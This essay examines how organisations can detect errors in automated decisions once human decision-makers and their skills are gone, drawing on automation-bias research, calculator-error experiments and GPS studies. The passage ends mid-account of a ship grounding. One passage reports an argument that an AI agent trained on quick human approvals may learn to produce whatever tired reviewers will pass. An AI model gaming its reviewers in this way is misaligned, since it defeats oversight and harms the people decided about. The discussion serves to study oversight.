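# Detecting errors in automated decisions after human decision-makers are gone

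## Errors, human benchmarks and the ways a wrong decision can be noticed

An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that decides cases without a person making the decision. Banks use such systems to approve loans, insurers to set prices, and public agencies to determine who qualifies for benefits. In many of these settings, people used to make the decisions, so anyone who doubted the software could compare its answers with theirs. The decisions people make on the same cases, which allow this comparison, are called a human benchmark. Once the software has taken over, staff stop producing the benchmark, and after some years they may no longer be able to. Without a benchmark, can the organisation still discover that its system is wrong?

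People often discuss the question using two everyday comparisons. Most people gave up long division when they got pocket calculators, apparently without much harm, while drivers who follow satellite navigation often suspect they have become worse at finding their own way. How well either comparison applies to a benefits office or a hospital depends on how people notice errors there.

### The argument in steps

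The worry runs as follows.

1. During parallel running, when people and the system decide the same cases over the same period, a difference between two answers flags a possible error in one of them.
2. When the people stop deciding, there are no second answers and so no differences, however many mistakes the system makes.
3. People who no longer decide cases gradually lose the ability to decide them unaided, a process known as deskilling.
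4. When someone later suspects a mistake, the remaining reviewers can neither find it nor confirm it.

Replacing human decision-makers can cause two separate losses, of human decisions and of the skill to make them. The human decisions stop on the day of the switch, but an agency can quickly get some back by paying experienced officers to decide a few hundred old files. Skill declines slowly and unnoticed, and rebuilding it may take years, or be impossible if no one is left to teach it. Either loss can occur without the other. After an agency dismisses its caseworkers, members of an appeals body may still keep the skill by deciding cases by hand every week. In a clinic where doctors read every scan with the software's markings already on the screen, each report has a doctor's name on it, but the doctors may still be getting worse at reading scans alone. The conclusion in step 4 follows only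 if both losses have occurred and there is no other way to notice the error.

The part about skill comes from the study of industrial plants where operators who once controlled the process by hand now monitor automatic controllers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how physical skill fades without use. A formerly experienced operator who takes over again may make the process swing around its target value, and will find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own clumsy corrections. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have.

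Bainbridge was even more pessimistic about monitoring. People cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it, so designers install alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. She called checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task", because the operator cannot follow its steps at its speed and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail.

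In her paper, she argues from plant experience and earlier laboratory studies, and does not measure how quickly skills fade. She also writes about machines whose errors people may have to catch within seconds or minutes. A benefit claim leaves a file that a reviewer can study for an afternoon, so the limits of attention and speed matter less. Her point about knowledge applies more readily to benefit claims, because a reviewer who decides a claim afresh needs much the same knowledge as the officer who once decided it.

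### What counts as an error

How much an organisation loses when people stop making its decisions depends on what "error" means in its work, and the word has three different meanings.

Some questions have a correct answer that does not depend on what anyone decides, such as whether an applicant had a job in March or whether a scan shows a cancer that a biopsy would confirm. For these questions, an error is an answer that does not match the facts, and a human decision is one fallible way to establish them.

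An error can also be a misapplied rule. If a regulation cuts a benefit after three missed appointments and the software cuts it after two, the fault lies in the mismatch between the text and the code. A lawyer and a programmer could find it with a handful of test cases, even if no officer had ever decided a claim. (Software can also apply the right rule to wrong data. The decision then passes this test and is still factually wrong.)

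For other decisions, an error means a departure from expert judgement. Whether a family's hardship is "exceptional", for example, has no answer beyond what competent people conclude after looking at the family's circumstances. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of toxic language in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where the right label varies with the person or community affected. The paper concludes that operators need guidance on what makes a decision good. If people stop making these judgements, a system trained on their old decisions will keep reproducing the standards of the years its data came from, and the only way to establish that a new answer is wrong is to ask people to judge again.

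One benefit claim can involve all three: what the claimant earned, whether the office applied the income threshold correctly, and whether the claimant had a good reason for filing late.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose a person and a machine each decide the same 10,000 claims, without seeing each other's answers, and disagree on 600. If each claim has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 600. Exactly one is wrong if the only choices are to pay or refuse, but both may be wrong if they are deciding an amount of money.

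The count of 600 gives no indication of which. Take the pay-or-refuse case, and let *m* be the number of claims on which only the machine is wrong, *h* the number on which only the person is wrong, and *s* the number on which both are. Then:

- *m* + *h* = 600
- the machine's errors = *m* + *s*
- the person's errors = *h* + *s*

The comparison gives only the sum of *m* and *h*. The machine might be wrong in 50 of the disputed claims and the person in 550, or the reverse. The two error totals add up to 600 + 2*s*, so at least one of the two made 300 or more errors, a rate of at least 3 per cent. The comparison can't detect the shared errors, *s*, because they are among the 9,400 claims on which both agree. Shared errors are likely to be numerous where person and machine read the same wrong database entry, or where the machine was trained on that person's past decisions.

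Someone has to decide the 600 disputed claims again to settle them. Estimating the shared errors, *s*, requires checking a sample of the agreed claims against evidence that neither the officer nor the machine used. If there were 200 shared errors, a random sample of 300 agreed claims would contain about six. It would also help to know how often two experienced officers disagree. If they differ on 500 claims in 10,000, then 600 differences with a machine are unremarkable.

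Once the human decision-maker is gone, the machine makes as many errors as before, but the number of disagreements falls from 600 to zero. If the machine makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims and a reviewer decides 300 randomly chosen claims afresh, about nine of those claims will contain an error. A capable reviewer might identify 70 per cent of the real errors (her detection rate) and wrongly mark 2 per cent of the correct decisions as errors (her false-alarm rate). She would mark about twelve claims, half of them rightly. If her skill declined until the rates were 40 and 5 per cent, she would mark about eighteen, of which fewer than four would be real errors. The office would see reported errors rise and might conclude that the machine had got worse, though it had not changed. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a review programme can keep running on schedule after its findings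 have become much less reliable.

### Five signals of error

An organisation can learn that a decision was wrong from five signals, one of which is disagreement in parallel running. The two losses damage some of these signals more than others.

| Signal | What it needs | After people stop deciding | After people lose the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel human decisions | Staff who decide the same cases without seeing the system's answers | Gone | Unreliable even if restored |
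| Later re-decision | A complete case file and someone able to decide it | Still possible | Unreliable |
| Observed outcomes | A later result that the decision itself did not hide or alter | Still possible | Possible, but easier to misread |
| Complaints and appeals | An affected person who knows of the decision and can contest it, and a competent body to hear the case | Still possible | Obvious mistakes only, unless the body keeps its own expertise |
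| Internal or independent checks | A written rule, test cases or a second source of data | Still possible | Possible while someone can design them |

Re-decision, in which skilled people decide a sample of cases again, is the nearest substitute for parallel running, and a small group can do it for a very large system. It works best as blind review, in which the reviewer has not seen the system's answer. The EDPS makes a similar distinction for pairs of human operators. The second can check the first one's decision, or both can assess the case at the same time without seeing each other's judgement, so that the first does not influence the second. The EDPS also describes the limits of sampling. Reviewers reach a case after the decision has taken effect, and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, especially if the system does badly on a small group.

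Outcomes are often a more reliable check, but they can mislead. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide from the Australian Gradient Institute, describe a system from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low-risk, and the records showed that they had died less often. Doctors recognised that this was because hospitals admitted asthmatics at once and watched them closely. A hospital that had used the predictions to send such patients home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The outcome data were accurate, but it took people who knew the ward to see what was wrong with the conclusion. Outcomes also often exist for only some cases. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

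Complaints can reveal errors without staff having to look for them, but only when someone has been harmed, suspects a mistake and has the means to pursue it. They also come mostly from people who lose out, because those who receive money by mistake have little reason to report it. Caetano and colleagues add that front-line staff used to hear objections on the spot, and that customers may not bother objecting to a machine they expect will never change. They recommend showing people the data and the provisional decision before it becomes final. In one of their examples, a number-plate reader mistook the text on a pedestrian's T-shirt for a car's registration. The motorist, who received the photograph with the fine, could see the mistake without any training and had the fine cancelled by phone before paying. Step 4 of the argument is weakest for errors like this, where recognising the fault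 is far easier than doing the original task.

An independent check is a second source of evidence that does not share the inputs or faults of the first. One American health programme used patients' past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Researchers then gathered biological measurements of the same patients' health and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs, partly because they had poorer access to care. The measurements revealed the error without a clinician having to decide the cases again, and a clinician working from the cost figures would probably have repeated it.

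A software fault can affect every customer at once, whereas a clerk who keeps making a mistake affects only the cases that clerk handles. Caetano and colleagues cite two case studies from Australia's royal commission into banking in which faults in automated lending systems persisted for a significant period without an accountable person noticing them or acting adequately. They think people doing the same work might have caught the faults sooner, but this is conjecture. A fault that repeats identically also leaves a pattern, so an auditor who looks for patterns is more likely to find it than to find a thousand unrelated mistakes.

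### When the reviewer has seen the answer

Many organisations have a person approve the system's output, but that person's agreement is not a safe human benchmark because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because no alert appeared. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The EDPS also reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That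 figure alone doesn't show whether the system was excellent or the officers had stopped judging for themselves.

Lawmakers have nonetheless relied heavily on human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from the advice of risk-assessment software, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release, and the departures typically made decisions worse. Training reduces automation bias but does not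 eliminate it. Green notes an exception in Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of a child-welfare screening tool's errors. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, which would explain why people who were competent at making decisions fail at checking an algorithm's.

Most of this evidence concerns people who can see the machine's answer. It gives strong reason to doubt human approval as a safeguard, but much weaker reason to doubt blind review, in which the reviewer decides without seeing that answer. Green himself notes experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion improved the results.

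Automation bias can affect a fully skilled person on their first day with the software. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing also wears skill away, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, and whose users must approve actions faster than they can examine them. They argue that people who mostly approve get less practice in seeking evidence and weighing alternatives, and that newcomers may never acquire the expertise. They add that if developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, the system may come to produce whatever a tired reviewer will pass, so that the human review that should have exposed errors helps to entrench them.

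This is a position paper, and its evidence on lasting decline is weaker than the evidence on automation bias. Some of it comes from users' own reports, and the paper describes a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model as initial. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out.

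The proposals from Mitchell and colleagues are useful whether or not the stronger claim holds, because several of them measure the reviewer's performance. One is to plant known errors in the output and count how many the reviewer catches, which gives a detection rate. Airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of baggage. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly work without the machine, which keeps them in practice and lets managers record their unaided performance. However, planted errors test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially increases its failures.

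### The case against the human benchmark

All of this assumes that the old human decisions were a useful benchmark, and there are good reasons to question that. Despite his doubts about human oversight, Green cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. Caetano and colleagues cite ample evidence of bias and random variation in human decisions, and note that an organisation that has never measured its staff may be "in the dark" about how good their decisions are. Two trained markers can give the same essay different grades. On this view, the human benchmark is a poor one, and an office would do better to rely on outcomes and formal tests. A tester can run ten thousand invented claims through software overnight, changing one fact at a time, to see exactly where the decision changes, which would be impossible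 with a caseworker.

This seems right for misapplied rules, and it is right for questions with an independent truth wherever that truth eventually becomes known for a fair sample of cases. It is much less convincing for matters of judgement, where a formal test can only encode what some group of people has already decided. Inconsistent human decisions can still be a useful benchmark. If several officers make mistakes independently, their mistakes partly cancel out over many cases, and a machine that leans consistently in one direction will stand out against their average.

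Using tests and outcome data also takes people who understand the work well enough to know what to test for and to recognize when a good-looking result makes no sense, as the doctors did with the asthma patients. They need experience to do this, and a system that rarely fails gives them little. For this reason, Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

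## Who notices when a calculator is wrong

Nearly everyone who uses a calculator learned at school to do the same sums by hand, so calculators are a good way to test whether people who can do a task notice when a machine gets it wrong. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to give false answers to certain problems. They ran three experiments with 482 American undergraduates, 362 of whom used this calculator.

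### A calculator that adds 15 per cent

The 240 students in Study 1 thought they were helping to test a tutoring program. Each solved six problems using a basic on-screen calculator. The calculator worked properly for half of them, but for the other 120 it added 15 per cent to two of the six answers and rounded the results to whole numbers. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 − 1,942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. It was correct on the other four problems, so the students had time to get used to it.

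Some students saw the problems as plain arithmetic, while others got word problems, such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, or the price of one credit hour when twelve cost $6,766. LaCour and colleagues expected the word problems to help, because people could compare the answer with something they already knew. They also made half the students wait four seconds for each answer, in case the delay prompted mental arithmetic.

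The measure of suspicion came from keystroke records. A student counted as suspicious on a problem if he or she either typed in the whole sum, saw the false answer and submitted the correct one, or typed in the sum at least twice. The calculator repeated the same false answer each time. A student who retyped the division, saw 648 again and submitted it still counted as suspicious, so the share who rejected the false answer may be lower than the published figures. But the measure misses anyone who had a doubt and did nothing about it.

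Of the 94 students who used the false calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21 per cent) showed suspicion. Of the 109 who used it for the division, 8 (7 per cent) did. With the accurate calculator, fewer than 2 per cent retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division, so false alarms were rare and students were not in the habit of double-checking.

At the end, the 120 participants could type feedback into a box on the screen, and only 4 said they had distrusted the calculator. At least 20 had behaved as if they distrusted it, so most of those with doubts did not report them.

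### Checking 6,766 ÷ 12

Catching the false division takes one line of mental arithmetic. Since 7,200 divided by 12 is 600 and 6,766 is less than 7,200, the answer must be below 600, so the calculator's 648 is too high.

A looser estimate would not have exposed the error. Someone who rounds 6,766 to 7,000 and 12 to 10 gets 700, which makes 648 look reasonable. To expose an error of 15 per cent, an estimate must be within 15 per cent of the true answer or set a firm limit, as the 7,200 does.

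The other method is to reverse the calculation. Multiplication undoes division, so if 648 were right, 648 × 12 would give 6,766, but it gives 7,776. A person can do this check without a feel for numbers, and even on the same calculator, provided the fault doesn't affect multiplication too. The subtraction is even easier to check. Four minus two is two, so 1,994 − 1,942 must end in 2, and 60 cannot be right.

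Teachers can train pupils to notice when a calculator is wrong. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* suggests teaching them to estimate a tricky calculation before using a calculator for the accurate answer. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated first and tended not to examine the answer afterwards.

### Larger errors and a small prize

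An error of 15 per cent may have been too subtle to notice. In Study 2, with 120 students at another university, the calculator added 120 per cent, which made the grandmother 114 years old and more than doubled the price of a credit hour. Study 3 repeated this with 122 students and, as an incentive, offered $5 gift cards to twelve of the top 15 per cent of performers. The percentages below are calculated from the counts.

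| | Error added | Suspicious of the subtraction | Suspicious of the division | Reported suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 15% | 20 of 94 (21%) | 8 of 109 (7%) | 4 of 120 (3%) |
| Study 2 | 120% | 53 of 87 (61%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 47 of 120 (39%) |
| Study 3, with prize | 120% | 53 of 96 (55%) | 28 of 94 (30%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

Some of the percentages printed for Study 3 do not match the counts beside them. The paper gives 52.21 per cent for 53 of 96, which is 55.2, and 38.30 per cent for 28 of 94, which is 29.8. The figure of 38.30 is correct for 36 of 94, the count on a different problem in the same study. Anyone with a calculator could have found these errors, but Times Higher Education, in *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019), reported that 47 per cent of students showed no suspicion about the 114-year-old. That number does not match either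 study's counts and seems to come from the misprinted percentages.

The prize appears to have made students try harder. They averaged 16.6 on a test of 28 mathematical questions, against 14.4 in the first two studies. Their suspicion did not rise reliably, but the evidence on this is limited. Between Study 2 and Study 3, suspicion doubled on the division problem and fell slightly on the subtraction problem, and a model covering both found no significant difference. LaCour and colleagues also did not randomly assign the prize within one experiment, and a chance of winning $5 is very different from the responsibility of approving a pension.

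In the last two studies, the calculator also gave answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. It gave the product of −9 and −7 a minus sign, and showed 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although half of a number smaller than one cannot be more than one. In Study 2, 42 of 72 users were suspicious of the wrong sign and 26 of 99 were suspicious of the impossible product. In Study 3, the figures were 29 of 75 for the sign and 36 of 94 for the product. These errors were no easier to notice than inflated answers.

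### Who became suspicious

The 28 questions measured numeracy, meaning how well a person understands and uses numbers. People who scored higher showed more suspicion in all three studies. In Study 1, each extra correct answer multiplied the odds of showing suspicion by about 1.2. Numerate students used the calculator about as often as everyone else, even for problems as easy as −9 × −7, but they were more likely to notice when it was wrong. The four-second delay made no detectable difference.

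Wording made no detectable difference in Study 1, where few students noticed anything. In Study 2, the stories multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. The estimate for Study 3 is even larger, but some of its models look unstable (one coefficient has a printed standard error of zero), so the estimate is good evidence only for the direction of the effect.

LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that raising the error from 15 to 120 per cent made students who saw the stories more likely to notice it, but had no significant effect on those who saw bare sums. An answer of 114 stands out more as a grandmother's age than as the difference between two four-digit numbers. If the same holds in an office, a reviewer who sees a claimant's circumstances has a better chance of noticing a bad decision than one who sees a row of codes, though nobody in these experiments reviewed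 anything like a claim.

On one further problem, the calculator worked correctly. Students had to simplify −5.25², where by convention the square applies only to 5.25 and the minus sign stays, so the answer is about −27.56. Only 7 of 120 got it right in Study 2 and 9 of 122 in Study 3. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself correctly but left the result positive because they believed that the two minus signs cancelled. People have no reason to suspect a wrong answer if they share the misunderstanding behind it.

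Students who became suspicious did not use the calculator any less on later problems. Both they and the students who noticed nothing had some reason to trust it. A real calculator almost always gives the right answer for the keys pressed, so a student who accepted 60 was relying on years of good experience, and checking every sum would waste a lot of time. But people also press the wrong keys and choose the wrong procedure, and a reliable calculator does not protect against either. LaCour and colleagues designed the false answers to imitate such mistakes.

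### Skill after years of calculator use

The students' failure to notice the error looks closer to automation bias than to deskilling. Most of them could presumably have subtracted 1,942 from 1,994 on paper, but they missed the error because they did not check. LaCour told Times Higher Education that students today have had less practice at calculating simple problems by hand than earlier generations. That may be so, but his experiments did not test this or show that calculators have made people worse at arithmetic. Nobody measured the students' skill before and after years of calculator use, or compared them with people who had grown up without calculators.

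LaCour and colleagues accept that calculators are now too common for a controlled experiment on whether they cause a general decline. Earlier researchers could still find classes that did without them. The question was controversial then and remained so. According to The Conversation's *Weapons of maths destruction*, sceptics predicted that pupils would become unable to do even simple sums, and as late as 2012 the British government announced that it intended to ban calculators from primary classrooms.

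*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for an English education charity, brings together two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54. Both compared pupils who had used calculators in lessons with pupils who had not. The results are effect sizes, the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A positive number means the calculator group scored higher, and the number of studies behind each estimate is in brackets.

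| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators in the test | 0.14 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation, calculators allowed in the test | 0.64 (29) | 0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (33) | 0.22 (12) |

On tests without calculators, which measure unaided performance, the effect is close to zero. An effect of 0.14 would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. The larger effects come from tests that allowed calculators, so they measure what pupils can do with a calculator.

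Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten, was an exception. Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 on unaided calculation, based on seven studies. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind the 1986 paper, concluded that sustained calculator use at that age appeared to damage basic skills. In the other grades, he found that average pupils' pencil-and-paper skills improved when they used calculators alongside traditional teaching. The traditional teaching matters because it meant these pupils were still learning to calculate by hand.

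Later evidence also suggests that the effect depends on how teachers and pupils use calculators. In England, the Calculator-Aware Number project gave primary pupils calculators while teaching them mental methods and expecting them to judge when a calculator was worth using. Hodgen and colleagues describe a 1998 follow-up by Ruthven, which found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent and used calculators less than a control group. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) cautions that there have been few comparative studies, and that access to calculators at home, which is probably tied to family circumstances, complicates the comparisons.

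Hodgen compared countries using international test data from 2007 and found that nine- and ten-year-olds did worse where calculator use was unrestricted than where schools restricted or banned it. Pupils four years older did better where use was unrestricted than where it was banned. Countries differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about calculators, but it fits the advice that young children should not use them every day.

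In a broader synthesis, Jamaal Young pooled three decades of meta-analyses on technology in mathematics teaching. According to a summary by NCM, Sweden's national centre for mathematics education, tools that did computation for the student had the largest positive effects on achievement. Achievement is a wider measure than unaided calculation, though, and a good score with a tool is little evidence of how the student would do without it.

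However, LaCour and colleagues cite several later studies in which heavier calculator use went with weaker mathematical skill. These are associations, and weaker students may just use calculators more often. There is slight evidence for this in Study 3, where students who took longer over the numeracy questions were more likely to use the calculator, but the first two studies showed no such pattern.

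The classroom research is good evidence that children can learn arithmetic with a calculator available, but much weaker evidence about adults who stop calculating for twenty years. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show what they retained. The studies in the two meta-analyses were also done between 1969 and 2002, before most people carried a calculator in their phone.

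### How far a claim resembles a sum

The classroom evidence broadly supports the view that society gave up long division without much harm, but it comes from pupils who kept practising. According to The Conversation, the technologist Conrad Wolfram thinks it is a waste that students spend up to 80 per cent of their time in mathematics classes learning and practising procedures. But this practice means that society still has a very large number of people who can check a calculator.

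It also means that neither of the two losses has happened to arithmetic. If someone doubts a sum, almost any adult can work it out again in a minute or two, even if nobody has been doing the same sum in parallel. A benefits agency that has dismissed its caseworkers has no comparable group of people to recheck a decision.

Some of an agency's work is arithmetic, and the same checks apply to it. Suppose a benefit pays 600 a month, reduced by half of whatever the claimant earns above 200. Someone who earns 500 should receive 600 − 150 = 450. If the system pays 350 instead, a reviewer can work backwards from the reduction of 250. If the system applied the formula correctly, it counted 500 of earnings above the threshold, or 700 in total. The reviewer can then find the mistake by checking the claimant's payslip, which shows 500.

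Now suppose the system pays nothing. Under this invented rule, the benefit reaches zero at earnings of 1,400, so a refusal shows only that the system used a figure of 1,400 or more. It might have been 1,450 or 14,000. Working backwards no longer recovers the input, because many inputs lead to the same output. Most decisions to grant or refuse something are like this. An official who judges whether a visitor will leave before a visa expires isn't doing a calculation that can be reversed. To check such a decision, a reviewer has to go back to the file and decide the case again.

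Estimates carry over a little better. People in technical fields sometimes say that those who make the best use of computers know the rough answer before the calculation. A benefits officer who has decided thousands of claims has a similar sense of what to expect. She will stop at a payment that looks odd for a family of that size on that wage, much as the students stopped at a grandmother of 114. But she acquired that sense by deciding claims. It will rarely catch a payment that is 15 per cent too low, and it may also be mistaken, since an unexpected decision can mean that the machine has departed from a bad habit of the office.

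An office can also estimate what its total payments should be, without anyone who can decide a claim. A fault that underpays everyone by 15 per cent is almost invisible in a single case, but an accountant would notice if the office paid out 10 million last month and 8.5 million this month to the same number of similar claimants. However, totals won't reveal a fault that overpays some people and underpays others by the same amount, or one that affects a group too small to noticeably change the total.

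The other difference is how people learn the skill. Children learn arithmetic at school whether or not an employer will want them to divide by hand, so an office that buys calculators doesn't reduce the number of people who can check them. But officers learn to decide claims mainly at work, so an office that automates the decisions also stops training new officers.

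## Satellite navigation, the sense of direction and a ship aground

People learn to find their way around a town mostly by going to places and getting lost, just as benefits officers learn by deciding claims. Satellite navigation removes that practice, so it is a closer parallel to an automated benefits office than the calculator is. The best-known system is the American Global Positioning System (GPS). A receiver calculates its position from satellites' radio signals, and software turns the position into directions.

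Psychologists have studied whether people who rely on GPS become worse at navigating without it. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 is a detailed example of a separate problem, which is that people may not notice when GPS is wrong.

### Fifty drivers in two virtual mazes

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed the drivers to estimate each one's lifetime hours of GPS use. They then tested how the drivers found their way without GPS in two computer mazes surrounded by mountains, trees and other landmarks.

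People can remember a route in two ways. They can build a mental map of where things are in relation to each other, which depends on a part of the brain called the hippocampus. Or they can learn a series of responses, such as turning left at the pyramids, which depends on another region, the caudate nucleus. Responses work well on a familiar route but can fail when someone approaches from a different direction. Following GPS directions is more like learning responses.

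In one maze, twelve paths led out from a centre, and participants saw them two at a time. One path in each pair had an object at the end. Once participants had learned which path to take, the experimenters paired the paths differently. Someone who remembered that the object was a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who remembered "go left at the pyramids" would tend to choose the wrong path. In the other maze, participants also drew a map from memory and described the landmarks they had noticed.

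Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures. GPS hours had a correlation of −0.22 with both the first test on the new pairs and map drawing, and −0.26 with the number of landmarks noticed. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. GPS hours had no detectable relation to how quickly people learned either maze.

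About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. They had not planned this follow-up, and many drivers had moved away. Among the 13, heavier GPS use in the meantime correlated with a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52) and on the second test with the new pairs (−0.68). But the correlation was 0.05 on the first test with the new pairs and −0.15 on the two tests combined, and neither differs reliably from zero. The estimates are also very imprecise. The interval around −0.68, for example, runs from −0.91 to −0.10.

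The paper reports 55 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance, and 16 of them are significant. All 16 link heavier use or dependence to worse performance. Chance alone would produce about three significant correlations, so there is probably some real relation, although many of the measures overlap and the 16 results are far from independent.

### Do poor navigators use GPS more?

GPS may weaken people's navigation skills by replacing practice, or people who have always got lost easily may use it more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that both may be true. An unconfident navigator may turn to GPS, practise less and get worse.

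Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out that poor navigators simply use GPS more. They reasoned that heavy users would rate their own sense of direction lower if they were using GPS to compensate for a poor one. But lifetime GPS hours barely correlated with these ratings (0.07). They concluded that GPS use had probably caused the decline, though they warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a small follow-up.

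The self-ratings are weak support for this conclusion. They had no significant relation to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the second test. They therefore cannot establish that heavy and light users started out equally able. People who felt dependent on GPS also rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.58). Among the 13 who returned, the correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating had an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which covers nearly all possible values.

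Topete and colleagues ran two studies of people from a Californian university, one online with 188 people and one in person with 61. They registered their plans for both in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They asked separately about different uses of GPS. People with a poorer self-rated sense of direction reported using turn-by-turn directions more often (a correlation of −0.46), as they would if they were compensating. For time and traffic estimates, which are useful even to people who know the way, the correlation was weaker and not significant (−0.18).

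Only the 61 people in the laboratory took an objective navigation test. They followed guided routes around a virtual campus, then pointed towards buildings they could not see and placed them on a blank map. Those who said they depended more on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with turn-by-turn use was −0.23 and not significant, but 61 people are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Topete and colleagues tested everyone only once, so their results cannot show whether the GPS use or the poor navigation came first.

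*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. A negative correlation here means that more GPS use went with worse performance.

| Ability | Pooled correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge, such as drawing a map of a place | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-reported sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
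| Wayfinding, such as planning and following a route | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The review rated 69 per cent of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. The wayfinding result is not statistically significant, and its interval is wide enough to include a fair amount of harm or benefit. The review also included studies in which people used GPS while finding their way, which do not measure unaided performance.

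In six experiments on environmental knowledge, researchers decided who would use GPS. GPS users did better in two, worse in two, and about the same in two. Five other studies asked people about their GPS habits, and heavier users did worse in all five. This is what one would expect if poor navigators choose to use GPS more, but it is not proof, because a short experiment could easily miss a decline that GPS use causes over years.

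In one of the six, Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. Those using GPS were worse at drawing the routes afterwards than those who had first walked them with a guide. This is good evidence that people learn less about a route when GPS directs them, but it doesn't show whether they lose the ability to learn routes. Another experiment, by Fajnerová and colleagues, apparently lasted three months and found no effect on how well people estimated directions, but Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high.

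A stronger test would randomly assign a large group of drivers to spend a year with or without GPS, and measure their unaided navigation before and after. On current evidence, heavy GPS users are somewhat worse navigators on average, and GPS use is a plausible but unproven cause.

### A loose cable near Bermuda

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston shortly after noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The 677-nautical-mile voyage normally took about 41 hours. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

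The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found nothing wrong. Half an hour into the voyage, he compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, a separate system that used radio transmitters on land, and the two were within about a mile of each other.

At 12:52, about 52 minutes after the ship left, the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. The antenna cable had partly separated from its connector. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over or kick it, but the investigators could not establish what had damaged it. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and then disappeared for the rest of the voyage.

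The receiver continued to give positions because the cruise line had set it to switch to dead reckoning whenever satellite data were unavailable. Dead reckoning calculates a ship's new position from its last known position, speed, heading and time. A ship that steers due north at 15 knots for two hours should be 30 nautical miles further north. But this calculation leaves out sideways drift from wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest on this voyage. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind was also pushing directly on the ship's tall sides.

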